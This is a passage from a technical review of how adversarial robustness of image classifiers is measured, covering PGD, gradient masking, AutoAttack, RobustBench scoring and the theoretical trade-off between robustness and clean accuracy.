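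For a few networks, a mathematical proof also gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein attacked an MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and their attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. The true value lies between these figures, so the 96.38% in the original paper was at least 2.4 points too high. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network with a similarly narrow range, from 32.24% to 32.64%, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Proofs are much less informative for most other networks. Croce and colleagues note that proven bounds often greatly understate robustness, especially for networks that weren't trained with such proofs in mind, so the leaderboard relies on attacks.

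### Steps, step sizes and vanishing gradients

PGD with too few steps, or steps that are too small, can stop before pixel values reach the edge of their allowed range. But more steps do not always help. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps on four adversarially trained networks, with seven step sizes from one hundredth of the radius to twice the radius. The loss soon levelled off at a lower value than an attack with an adjustable step size reached. The best fixed step size also differed between networks, so a setting that works well on one may make another look more robust than it is.

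Cross-entropy causes a larger problem. A network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit and $p_i$ the probability for class *i*, and *y* is the correct class, the gradient that PGD follows is

$$\nabla_x L=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

Every term in the gradient approaches zero as $p_y$ approaches 1. If the correct class's logit is 10 higher than each of the others, each wrong class has a probability of about 0.00005, which is small but usable. Multiplying every logit by 20 leaves the predictions unchanged but widens the gap to 200, and the wrong probabilities fall to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Single-precision arithmetic rounds that to zero. The gradient and its sign are then exactly zero, so PGD doesn't move from its starting point.

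Croce and Hein found this in a CIFAR-10 network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (2019), which has a clean accuracy of 81.3%. A PGD attack on cross-entropy reduced accuracy only to 79.7%, while a combination of attacks reduced it to 40.2%. Dividing the logits by a constant alone made PGD effective again. The original paper had reported 43.2% accuracy under attack, so its own test had largely avoided the problem.

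Across 43 networks, the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. The best fixed-step version of PGD on cross-entropy left the networks with an average accuracy of 54.8%. Automatic step-size adjustment lowered this to 54.0%, and also replacing cross-entropy with another loss lowered it to 48.5%.

### Gradient masking and the defences of 2018

Vanishing gradients are one form of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients stop being useful to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose robustness to white-box attacks had been claimed but not proved. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits that each paper had set for the attacker.

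They used different techniques for different obstacles, as three of the defences show. All figures are for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, or about 8/255.

| Defence | What obstructs the gradient | Accuracy in the original paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | Rounding | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
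| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | A very long chain of computation | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten digits, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually changes no digits, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the network forwards with the real encoding but computes the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth ramp. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough for an attack that takes many steps. BPDA also defeated PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up each image before classification.

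Random resizing, used as a defence, makes each gradient depend on a random draw that will not recur. An attack can account for this by averaging the gradient over many draws. The paper that proposed the defence had described an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible.

The two defences without masked gradients both used adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, and a related method kept 15% at about half the radius. Adversarial training combined with thermometer encoding scored 30%, worse than adversarial training alone. The combined network had trained against a weak attack on the encoded images and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

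Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of gradient masking:

- a one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps
- a black-box attack, which sees only the network's outputs, does better than a white-box attack
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none
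- a larger radius does not lower accuracy

They warned that the list might not cover every case, but others began to treat it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, focusing particularly on defences that inject random noise into the network. A warning sign is good evidence of masking, but a defence with no warning signs may still be masking its gradients.

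### AutoAttack

Athalye and colleagues recommend an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. Designing one takes skill and time, and the result depends on who does it. Croce and Hein wanted a minimum test that anyone could run without tuning. Their AutoAttack consists of four attacks with fixed settings, and a model counts as robust on an image only if all four fail.

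| Attack | How it searches | What it repairs | Largest shortfall against the best of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD on cross-entropy with an automatic step size | Badly chosen step sizes | 89 points |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | The same search with a different loss, for nine target classes | Vanishing cross-entropy gradients | Under 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction | Some kinds of gradient masking | 59 points |
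| Square Attack | Changes random squares of the image and keeps changes that help | Dependence on gradients | 70 points |

APGD starts with a step of twice the radius. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best point so far. This schedule lets APGD explore the ball with large steps before refining the result with smaller ones.

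The second attack replaces cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its simpler, untargeted form, this is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 7 and 2, the loss is −3/8. Multiplying all the logits by 20 changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss is still −3/8 and its gradient does not vanish. The value rises above zero only when the network's answer is wrong.

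FAB and Square Attack add variety to the test. FAB minimises the size of the change instead of maximising a loss inside a fixed ball. Square Attack uses only the network's output scores and queries the network up to 5,000 times per image.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published networks without random components, and accuracy was below the published figure for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its original test had used 180 restarts. They also adapted AutoAttack to nine randomised cases by averaging gradients over 20 draws, and accuracy fell by more than 10 points in seven of them.

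The original CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, down from an earlier figure of 47.04%. (Mądry and colleagues published 45.8% and a slightly different clean accuracy, so the two earlier figures probably come from different copies of the network.) PGD had overstated its robustness by only two or three points. This fits their conjecture that other gradient-based attacks would do little better on such a network, but the conjecture fails badly for some other defences. Of the paper's 25 CIFAR-10 networks with a radius of 8/255, seven had reported accuracies above 47.04% but then scored below 44.04%. One of them fell from 66.9% to 26.9%. Someone who chose a method by its published PGD score could easily have picked one less robust than the 2017 original.

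### How RobustBench scores a model

The leaderboard uses AutoAttack as its standard test. According to Croce and colleagues, an entry must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the image, give the same output each time for the same image, and classify without running an optimisation loop. These rules exclude the main techniques that defeated PGD in 2018. The maintainers run the test themselves when they have the weights, and mark other scores as unverified.

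They also added an automatic warning after one network exposed a weakness in AutoAttack. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2020) had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, but more than ten points of the drop came from Square Attack after the gradient-based attacks had finished, which is one of the warning signs of masking. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one lowered accuracy to 7.4%. The warning now appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks.

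That rule helps in reading *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). During training, the network samples a class from its predicted probabilities and receives a reward if the class is correct. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 250-step PGD was 55.8%, compared with 5.0% after standard training. The attack used an ℓ2 radius of 7.0, fourteen times the usual 0.5, so a score that high is itself a reason for suspicion. Successive PGD gradients pointed in similar directions on the standard network, with a cosine of about 0.8, but on the new one the cosine was about −0.2 and the attack kept reversing direction.

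Almost all of the advantage disappeared under other attacks. The new network scored 16.7% under APGD-CE, and the standard one scored 15.4%. Under Square Attack, the figures were 12.0% and 11.6%. The new network scored 8.3% on adversarial examples made on the standard network. Zou and colleagues conclude that the reward-based training makes adversarial examples harder for PGD to find but does not remove them.

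They also report a real gain from combining it with adversarial training, which scores 36.3% under APGD-CE against 24.9% for adversarial training alone. This result is more promising because the gain also holds under Square Attack. However, for all four of their networks, the score under Square Attack is 1.8 to 3.0 points below the lowest score under a gradient-based attack. By RobustBench's rule, all of these evaluations need an adaptive attack before the scores can be trusted.

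### When AutoAttack misleads

Even a network that meets the leaderboard's rules can get an inflated score. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) add an operator to networks that have already been adversarially trained. For each channel of signals inside the network, they compute the mean and standard deviation over the training images. The operator replaces any signal close to the mean with the mean and leaves other signals unchanged. They argue that small variations around the mean carry little information but that an attacker can exploit them.

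Inside that band, the output is constant, so its gradient is zero. Amini and colleagues note that this hinders training, so they add the operator after training. The zero gradient also hinders gradient-based attacks. BPDA avoids this problem by computing the output with the real operator and the gradient with a more useful slope.

On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, the unmodified network scores 42.67% under AutoAttack. Adding MeanSparse raises the score by 2.1 points to 44.78%, which Amini and colleagues present as a record. But under APGD with BPDA, the modified network scores 42.25%, which is 0.4 points below the unmodified network's AutoAttack score.

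The CIFAR-10 table shows the same reversal for two other MeanSparse networks and for a 2021 defence that adds a neural ODE, a layer based on differential equations.

| Addition to an existing network | Original network, AutoAttack | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse (CIFAR-100) | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| MeanSparse (CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
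| MeanSparse (CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable neural ODE (CIFAR-10) | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

The stronger attack on the neural ODE included adversarial examples made on the original network. Testing with such examples takes little compute and makes sense for any defence added to an existing model.

RobustBench lists the best known accuracy beside the AutoAttack score, and its website describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary. The two columns differ by more than 0.2 points for only five of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries. This is reassuring for ordinary adversarially trained networks, but the evidence is limited because the columns also agree when nobody has submitted a stronger attack on a network.

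### Other radii and other norms

A larger ball contains every smaller ball around the same image, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows. Its value at 8/255 is therefore a minimum for smaller radii but not for larger ones, where accuracy can fall quickly. Croce and Hein tested one type of randomised classifier that scored 48.0% at 4/255 and 9.9% at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues found a sharp drop for their MNIST network just beyond the training radius of 0.3.

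No classifier can do well at very large radii. If an attacker may change each pixel by half the full range, every picture can become the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give all of them the same answer, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7.

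Scores under different norms are also hard to convert. Every change with an ℓ2 length of at most *r* also has an ℓ∞ size of at most *r*, so the true robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 is a lower bound on robust accuracy for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.031. The usual ℓ2 test uses a radius of 0.5, which is sixteen times as large. With that radius, an attacker who changes every value in a CIFAR image equally can move each by only about 2.3 levels out of 255. The true robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is therefore a lower bound only for ℓ∞ changes of up to about 2.3/255. A network may do better than these bounds suggest, but establishing that requires a separate test under the other norm.

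## What theory says about robustness and accuracy

Attacks measure how robust a trained network is, but they cannot show whether a better network is possible. When Mądry and colleagues trained their wide CIFAR-10 network against PGD, its clean accuracy fell by 7.9 points. The drop could come from the images themselves, from having too few of them, or from the training method, and theorists have proved results that favour each explanation. Most of the proofs concern artificial data simple enough to analyse exactly, so how well they explain the drop depends on how closely photographs resemble that data.

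### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and *d* + 1 features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases},\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1).$$

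The feature $x_1$ matches the label with probability *p*. The other *d* features are weak. Each is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of size η that has the same sign as the label. With *p* = 0.95, *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 95% of the time, while the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features keeps the mean the same but reduces the standard deviation to 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time.

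Now suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.06. This is small compared with the weak features' spread, and far too little to flip $x_1$. But if the attacker moves every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, each one's mean goes from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, and their average gives the wrong label about 99.9% of the time.

A cleverer use of the weak features does not help. Let *e* be the clean error of any classifier at all. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the attacker's ℓ∞ radius is at least 2η, then

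$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,e .$$

With *p* = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only $x_1$ reaches it.

The proof uses an attack that gives the weak features of one class exactly the distribution they have in the other class. An attacked example with *y* = +1 and a correct $x_1$ then looks just like an unaltered example with *y* = −1 and a wrong $x_1$, so a classifier that labels one correctly mislabels the other. Because $x_1$ is correct in 95% of attacked examples and wrong in only 5% of clean ones, giving up one point of clean accuracy on the rare examples can raise robust accuracy by up to 19 points.

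Adversarial training trades some clean accuracy for robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for η of at least 0.04 in the same example, a support vector machine (a standard linear method) has over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy after standard training. After adversarial training, it ignores the weak features and has 95% clean and robust accuracy.

The theorem holds even with unlimited training data, but only if the reliable feature is imperfect. If *p* were 1, $x_1$ alone would give perfect accuracy with or without an attack. The result also depends on the attack radius. If the attacker can change each feature by only 0.01, the simple average still classifies 97.7% of examples correctly. The classes must also overlap, so that a slightly altered member of one class can pass for an ordinary member of the other. This seems unlikely for frogs and trucks when the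 alteration is 8/255 per pixel value, which people barely notice.

Tsipras and colleagues anticipated this objection. People are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. Even if an accurate robust classifier exists, current networks may get some of their accuracy from these patterns and lose it when adversarial training stops them from using the patterns.

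### Natural error, boundary error and TRADES

A classifier can fail under attack on an image it already got wrong, or on one it got right that lies close to the decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the rates of these failures natural error and boundary error:

$$R_{\text{rob}}=R_{\text{nat}}+R_{\text{bdy}} .$$

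Mądry and colleagues' wide network had a natural error of 12.7% and a robust error of 54.2% under 20-step PGD, so its boundary error was at least 41.5%.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the two errors conflict. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that labels every segment correctly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every point lies within ε of the other class. A classifier that always predicts the same class has a natural error and a robust error of 50% each.

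Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each error. If *f*(*x*) is the network's output, it minimises

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac1\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The left-hand term of the TRADES loss rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The right-hand term penalises any allowed change to an image that alters the network's output, whether or not that output was correct. PGD adversarial training uses only the loss against the correct label on altered images, so the user cannot directly weigh clean images against altered ones. The inner attack in TRADES maximises the difference between the network's outputs on the unaltered and altered images. It starts from a little random noise because this difference is at its minimum, with zero gradient, at the unaltered image.

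For two classes, Zhang and colleagues proved that an objective of this form limits how far robust error can exceed the lowest possible natural error. They also proved that the limit is tight for some distributions, so improving it requires assumptions about the data. They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different weights on the second term.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
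|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about four. Increasing it from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by only six more points and lowered clean accuracy by another five. Zhang and colleagues go too far in reading these results as verification of their theory of the trade-off. The equation for robust error holds by definition, and it would hold even for a classifier that made neither kind of error. The table shows what one method achieves with one network and 50,000 images. On MNIST, the same increase in weight lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

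### Classes that lie far apart

If the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy came from classes that nearly touch, images from different classes should lie within two perturbation radii of each other, so that an attacker could move both to the same point. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from every image to the nearest training image with a different label, using the ℓ∞ norm and pixel values from 0 to 1.

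| Image set | Twice the usual radius | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a few broad classes) | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 levels in some pixel value, and perturbing both images toward each other can close only 16 levels of that gap. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

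If possible images of different classes are always at least 2*r* apart, there is a classifier that makes no errors on unaltered images or on images changed by less than *r*. It assigns each input to the class containing the nearest possible image. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2*r* from the others. After a change smaller than *r*, it is still less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from the others, so the classifier gives the same answer. Yang and colleagues conclude from this that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is not intrinsic to image classification.

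Constructing this classifier requires every possible image of every class, but a training set contains only a sample. A new photograph of a frog will probably differ from each frog in the training set by far more than eight levels at some pixel, just as it differs from the trucks, so the measured gap does not show how to classify it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns all possible images whereas their measurements concern existing data sets, and they leave open how to train such a classifier.

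The measurement is also weaker evidence against Tsipras and colleagues than it appears, because finite data in many dimensions can look widely separated even when the classes overlap. Yang and colleagues point out that the 2018 construction violates separation because its normal distributions overlap, but a sample from those distributions would easily pass the same test. In the example with 10,000 weak features, any two of 50,000 sampled points would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, while the attacker can change each feature by only 0.06. Yet no classifier can exceed 95% accuracy on new points both with and without the attack.

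Their experiments support a narrower claim, that current methods generalise poorly. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the figures were about 93% and 43.5%. Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Adding it to TRADES with a weight of 6 raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and clean accuracy from 84.5% to 84.7%. Adding it to plain adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy. The standard network had 93.8% clean accuracy, so most of the gap in clean accuracy remained.

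### Why robust learning can need more examples

Even when an accurate robust classifier exists, finding it may take more data than finding one that is accurate only on clean inputs. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes of points scattered around opposite centres, θ\* and −θ\*. Each feature has a mean of magnitude about 1 and noise with a standard deviation proportional to $d^{1/4}$, where *d* is the number of features. In this setting, one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% clean error.

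That classifier uses the example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. Each weight is mostly noise. On a clean test point, the noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up the *d* weighted features, leaving a signal of about *d*. An attacker's changes all push the score the same way, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example, and shift it by about ε × *d* × $d^{1/4}$, which exceeds the signal when *d* is large. Averaging *n* examples divides the noise in the weights by √*n*, so the signal exceeds the attacker's shift once *n* reaches roughly ε²√*d*.

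Schmidt and colleagues proved that a sample of this order is enough and that no learning algorithm can manage with many fewer. If

$$n\le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

for a certain constant *c*, the expected robust error is about 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. The square root of CIFAR's 3,072 pixel values is about 55, but the unknown constants mean that this is no forecast of how many more photographs a robust network needs.

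How many extra examples robustness requires depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed features that are always +1 or −1, roughly like the black and white pixels of MNIST. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 does not, because rounding removes any change smaller than 1. The thresholds that Mądry and colleagues found in their MNIST network work in much the same way.

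This theorem is about robust accuracy and does not by itself explain a drop in clean accuracy. In the model with normally distributed noise, a single training example is enough for a learner to do well on clean data.

### When correct extra examples raise the error

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2020) offers an explanation for the fall in clean accuracy. It analyses linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. In the case it considers, the true weights have no clean or robust error, and when several sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, the learner chooses the one with the smallest Euclidean length. Adding correctly labelled examples can still make the learner's predictions worse.

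Suppose the true weights on two features are 1 and 0, and the training data so far contain no information about either. The learner chooses the smallest-norm weights that fit the data, so it sets both to 0, which is off by 1 for the first weight and correct for the second. It then receives an example in which both features equal 1 and the correct output is 1. The weights must now add up to 1, and the smallest-norm solution is ½ and ½. The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight, which was right, is now off by ½.

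Whether this is an improvement depends on the inputs that occur in practice. If the two features are uncorrelated and their average squared values are 1 and 10, the mean squared prediction error is 1 × 1² = 1 before the extra example and 1 × ¼ + 10 × ¼ = 2.75 after it. The extra example was correct, but because the learner prefers short solutions, it halved the error in the first weight and introduced an equally large error in the second, which affects predictions more. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this cannot happen once the combined data determine every weight, so the harm comes from having too little data.

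Unlabelled data can help because they show which features vary most. In robust self-training, a network trained in the standard way on the labelled images assigns labels to a large unlabelled set. A new network then trains on all of these images, both unaltered and adversarially altered. Applying the same principle to the small example means keeping predictions on typical inputs as close as possible to the original ones while still requiring the weights to add up to 1. The weights become 10/11 and 1/11, and the error falls to about 0.09. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, an earlier paper on the same idea, found that self-training removed most of the extra error when a smooth curve had to fit a staircase.

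 The gap in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) also shrank as the number of training points grew.

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for linear regression with noiseless labels and unlimited unlabelled data, self-training gives a model whose clean error is never higher than the standard solution's and whose robust error equals its clean error. On CIFAR-10, self-training removed part of the increase in clean error that adversarial training causes. All figures below are for a 20-step PGD attack with a radius of 8/255.

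| Training | Extra unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |

A fair comparison gives both methods the same images. Adversarial training has 7.9 points less clean accuracy than standard training when neither uses the extra images, and 4.6 points less when both do. At smaller radii, Raghunathan and colleagues found that robust self-training had higher clean accuracy than standard training at every size of labelled training set they tried, but the standard networks in that comparison did not use the unlabelled images.

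Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) proved in *Robust Alignment* that, in the 2018 model with normally distributed noise, on the order of √*d* unlabelled examples can close the gap between standard and robust learning. They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified correctly classified images that a change of only 0.8/255 could push across the decision boundary. Weakening the attack on these images during training raised clean accuracy and barely affected robust accuracy, whereas weakening it on the other images reduced robustness. Some of the usual loss of clean accuracy therefore seems to come from attacking every image equally hard, which no theorem requires.

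### The 2026 theorems on boundaries and transformers

The Bayes classifier is the one with the fewest possible errors on clean data, given full knowledge of how the data arise. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, bound how far robustness can move a classifier away from it. They consider two classes and allow classifiers of any shape. Let $A_0$ be the region that the Bayes classifier assigns to one class, and $A_\varepsilon$ the region that minimises robust error at radius ε. Within any bounded part of the input space,

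$$d_H(A_\varepsilon,A_0)\le\begin{cases}C\sqrt\varepsilon&\text{if the Bayes boundary may have corners,}\\C\,\varepsilon&\text{if it is smooth.}\end{cases}$$

The Hausdorff distance $d_H$ is the greatest distance from any point in either region to the other region. Halving the radius halves the bound for a smooth boundary but lowers it by only 29% for a boundary with corners.

A one-dimensional example shows why the boundary moves. The Bayes boundary lies where the two classes are equally common. Under attack, any point within ε of the boundary counts as an error, so the best robust boundary lies where the density of one class ε to the left equals the density of the other class ε to the right. If the densities change smoothly, the robust boundary is a small multiple of ε from the Bayes boundary.

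An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$. For 3,072 pixel values and a radius of 8/255, this factor is about 0.999, so the bound hardly shrinks with the radius. The new exponents don't depend on the dimension, although the constant $C$ still does. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite samples, but it requires far more examples than any image dataset could provide. Ignoring constants, it needs at least $\varepsilon^{-3d/2}$ examples, which is more than $10^{6900}$ for CIFAR-sized images at 8/255.

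Morris and colleagues describe the 2018 construction as a conflict for linear classifiers and contrast it with their own result for unrestricted classifiers. The 2018 theorem also covers every classifier, so this contrast does not explain why the two results are compatible. They are compatible because the new theorem assumes continuous densities, whereas $x_1$ in the 2018 construction takes only two values, and because the new theorem describes one fixed distribution as the radius shrinks, whereas the 2018 theorem applies only when the radius is at least 2η. The new theorem also does not apply to the widely separated classes of Yang and colleagues, because it assumes that there is no empty space between the classes. It bounds the position of the decision boundary, and the effect on clean accuracy depends on how many images lie near that boundary.

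Kumano (2026) asks whether a network can carry robustness over to new tasks, in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*. A transformer can learn a task from labelled examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Kumano analyses simplified transformers with linear attention, trained on many two-class tasks with normally distributed data. The tasks have the same means and covariances up to a random rotation. The labelled examples are clean, and the attacker changes only the point to be classified, within an ℓ2 radius.

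If the transformer has enough layers and is adversarially trained on *T* tasks with *N* examples each, its robust error on a new task exceeds the lowest possible by at most about a constant times (1/√*T* + 1/*N*). With standard training, a fixed gap remains even with unlimited tasks and examples, except in special cases such as when all features have the same variance. Kumano also proves that adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data, and that robust prediction needs on the order of √*d* times as many examples as standard prediction to reach the same excess error.

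The best robust classifier loses clean accuracy because it relies less on features with low variance. With mean μ and covariance Σ, the best weights on clean data are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ and the best robust weights are $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$, where τ grows with the attack radius. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The best clean classifier gives the second feature 40 times the weight of the first because the second varies so little. Its clean accuracy is 98.7%, but an attack of radius 0.51 reduces this to almost zero. The best robust classifier for this radius gives the second feature a fifth of the weight of the first, and has 84.6% clean accuracy and 69.1% robust accuracy.

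Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on photographs, a setting the theorems do not cover. On Tiny ImageNet classes that the networks had not seen, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

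### What an experiment could check

Experiments can test predictions from the other results, at least on artificial data, but they can't test the split into natural and boundary error because it is true by definition.

| Result | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | Removing weak features makes standard training more robust and less accurate | Seen with linear classifiers on two MNIST digits |
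| Yang and colleagues | Better generalisation raises clean and robust accuracy together | Dropout did this for TRADES, but not for plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Robust accuracy keeps rising with more data after clean accuracy levels off | Seen on SVHN |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | The loss of clean accuracy shrinks with more labelled or unlabelled data | Seen on CIFAR-10 |
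| Morris and colleagues | The robust boundary approaches the Bayes boundary at a rate of at least √ε, or ε if it is smooth | Needs artificial data, because nobody knows the Bayes boundary for photographs |
| Kumano | Standard training stays less robust than adversarial training however many tasks it uses | Consistent with simulations using 100 features |

Varying the size of the training set is the clearest way to test the two explanations. If photographs resemble the 2018 construction, some loss of clean accuracy will remain however many labelled images are available, but if the finite-data account is right, the loss will approach zero as more are added. Existing results conflict. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when training sets were small, especially on MNIST, and hurt it when they were large. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss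 was largest on small subsets of CIFAR-10 and shrank as the subsets grew.

The loss of accuracy from adversarial training may grow and then shrink as the amount of data increases. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues (2020) that this happens when the attacker is weak enough, with the loss eventually disappearing, but that the loss persists against a strong attacker even with unlimited data. To test whether the loss levels off above zero, an experiment would have to hold the network and the attack's norm and radius fixed while increasing the number of labelled images well beyond CIFAR-10's 50,000.

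## How much clean accuracy robust models lose on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards show how much clean accuracy existing robust models lose and how that loss has changed since 2018. They can't be used to tell whether enough data would eliminate the loss, because their entries differ in network, training images and method all at once.

RobustBench lists clean accuracy beside robust accuracy, but each of its tables includes at most one model with standard training for comparison. *VanillaBench*, which Niklas Bunzel of the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology published in July 2026, adds more models with standard training.

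### The average gap

Bunzel took 186 models from four RobustBench tables and compared each model's clean accuracy with that of several standard models. One standard model has the same architecture as the robust model (the same type, number and width of layers). The others come from Papers with Code, a website that collects published benchmark results, and include the best and the median standard model for each data set.

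| RobustBench table | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to same architecture | Gap to median standard model | Gap to best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 | −11.41 | −12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 | −7.11 | −7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 | −24.34 | −29.47 |
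| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 | −9.48 | −17.88 |

Comparing models with the same architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of the training method. On CIFAR-10, the robust models' clean accuracy is 7.59 points lower than that of the matching standard networks. The standard networks get only about 5% of images wrong, so the robust models make roughly two and a half times as many errors.

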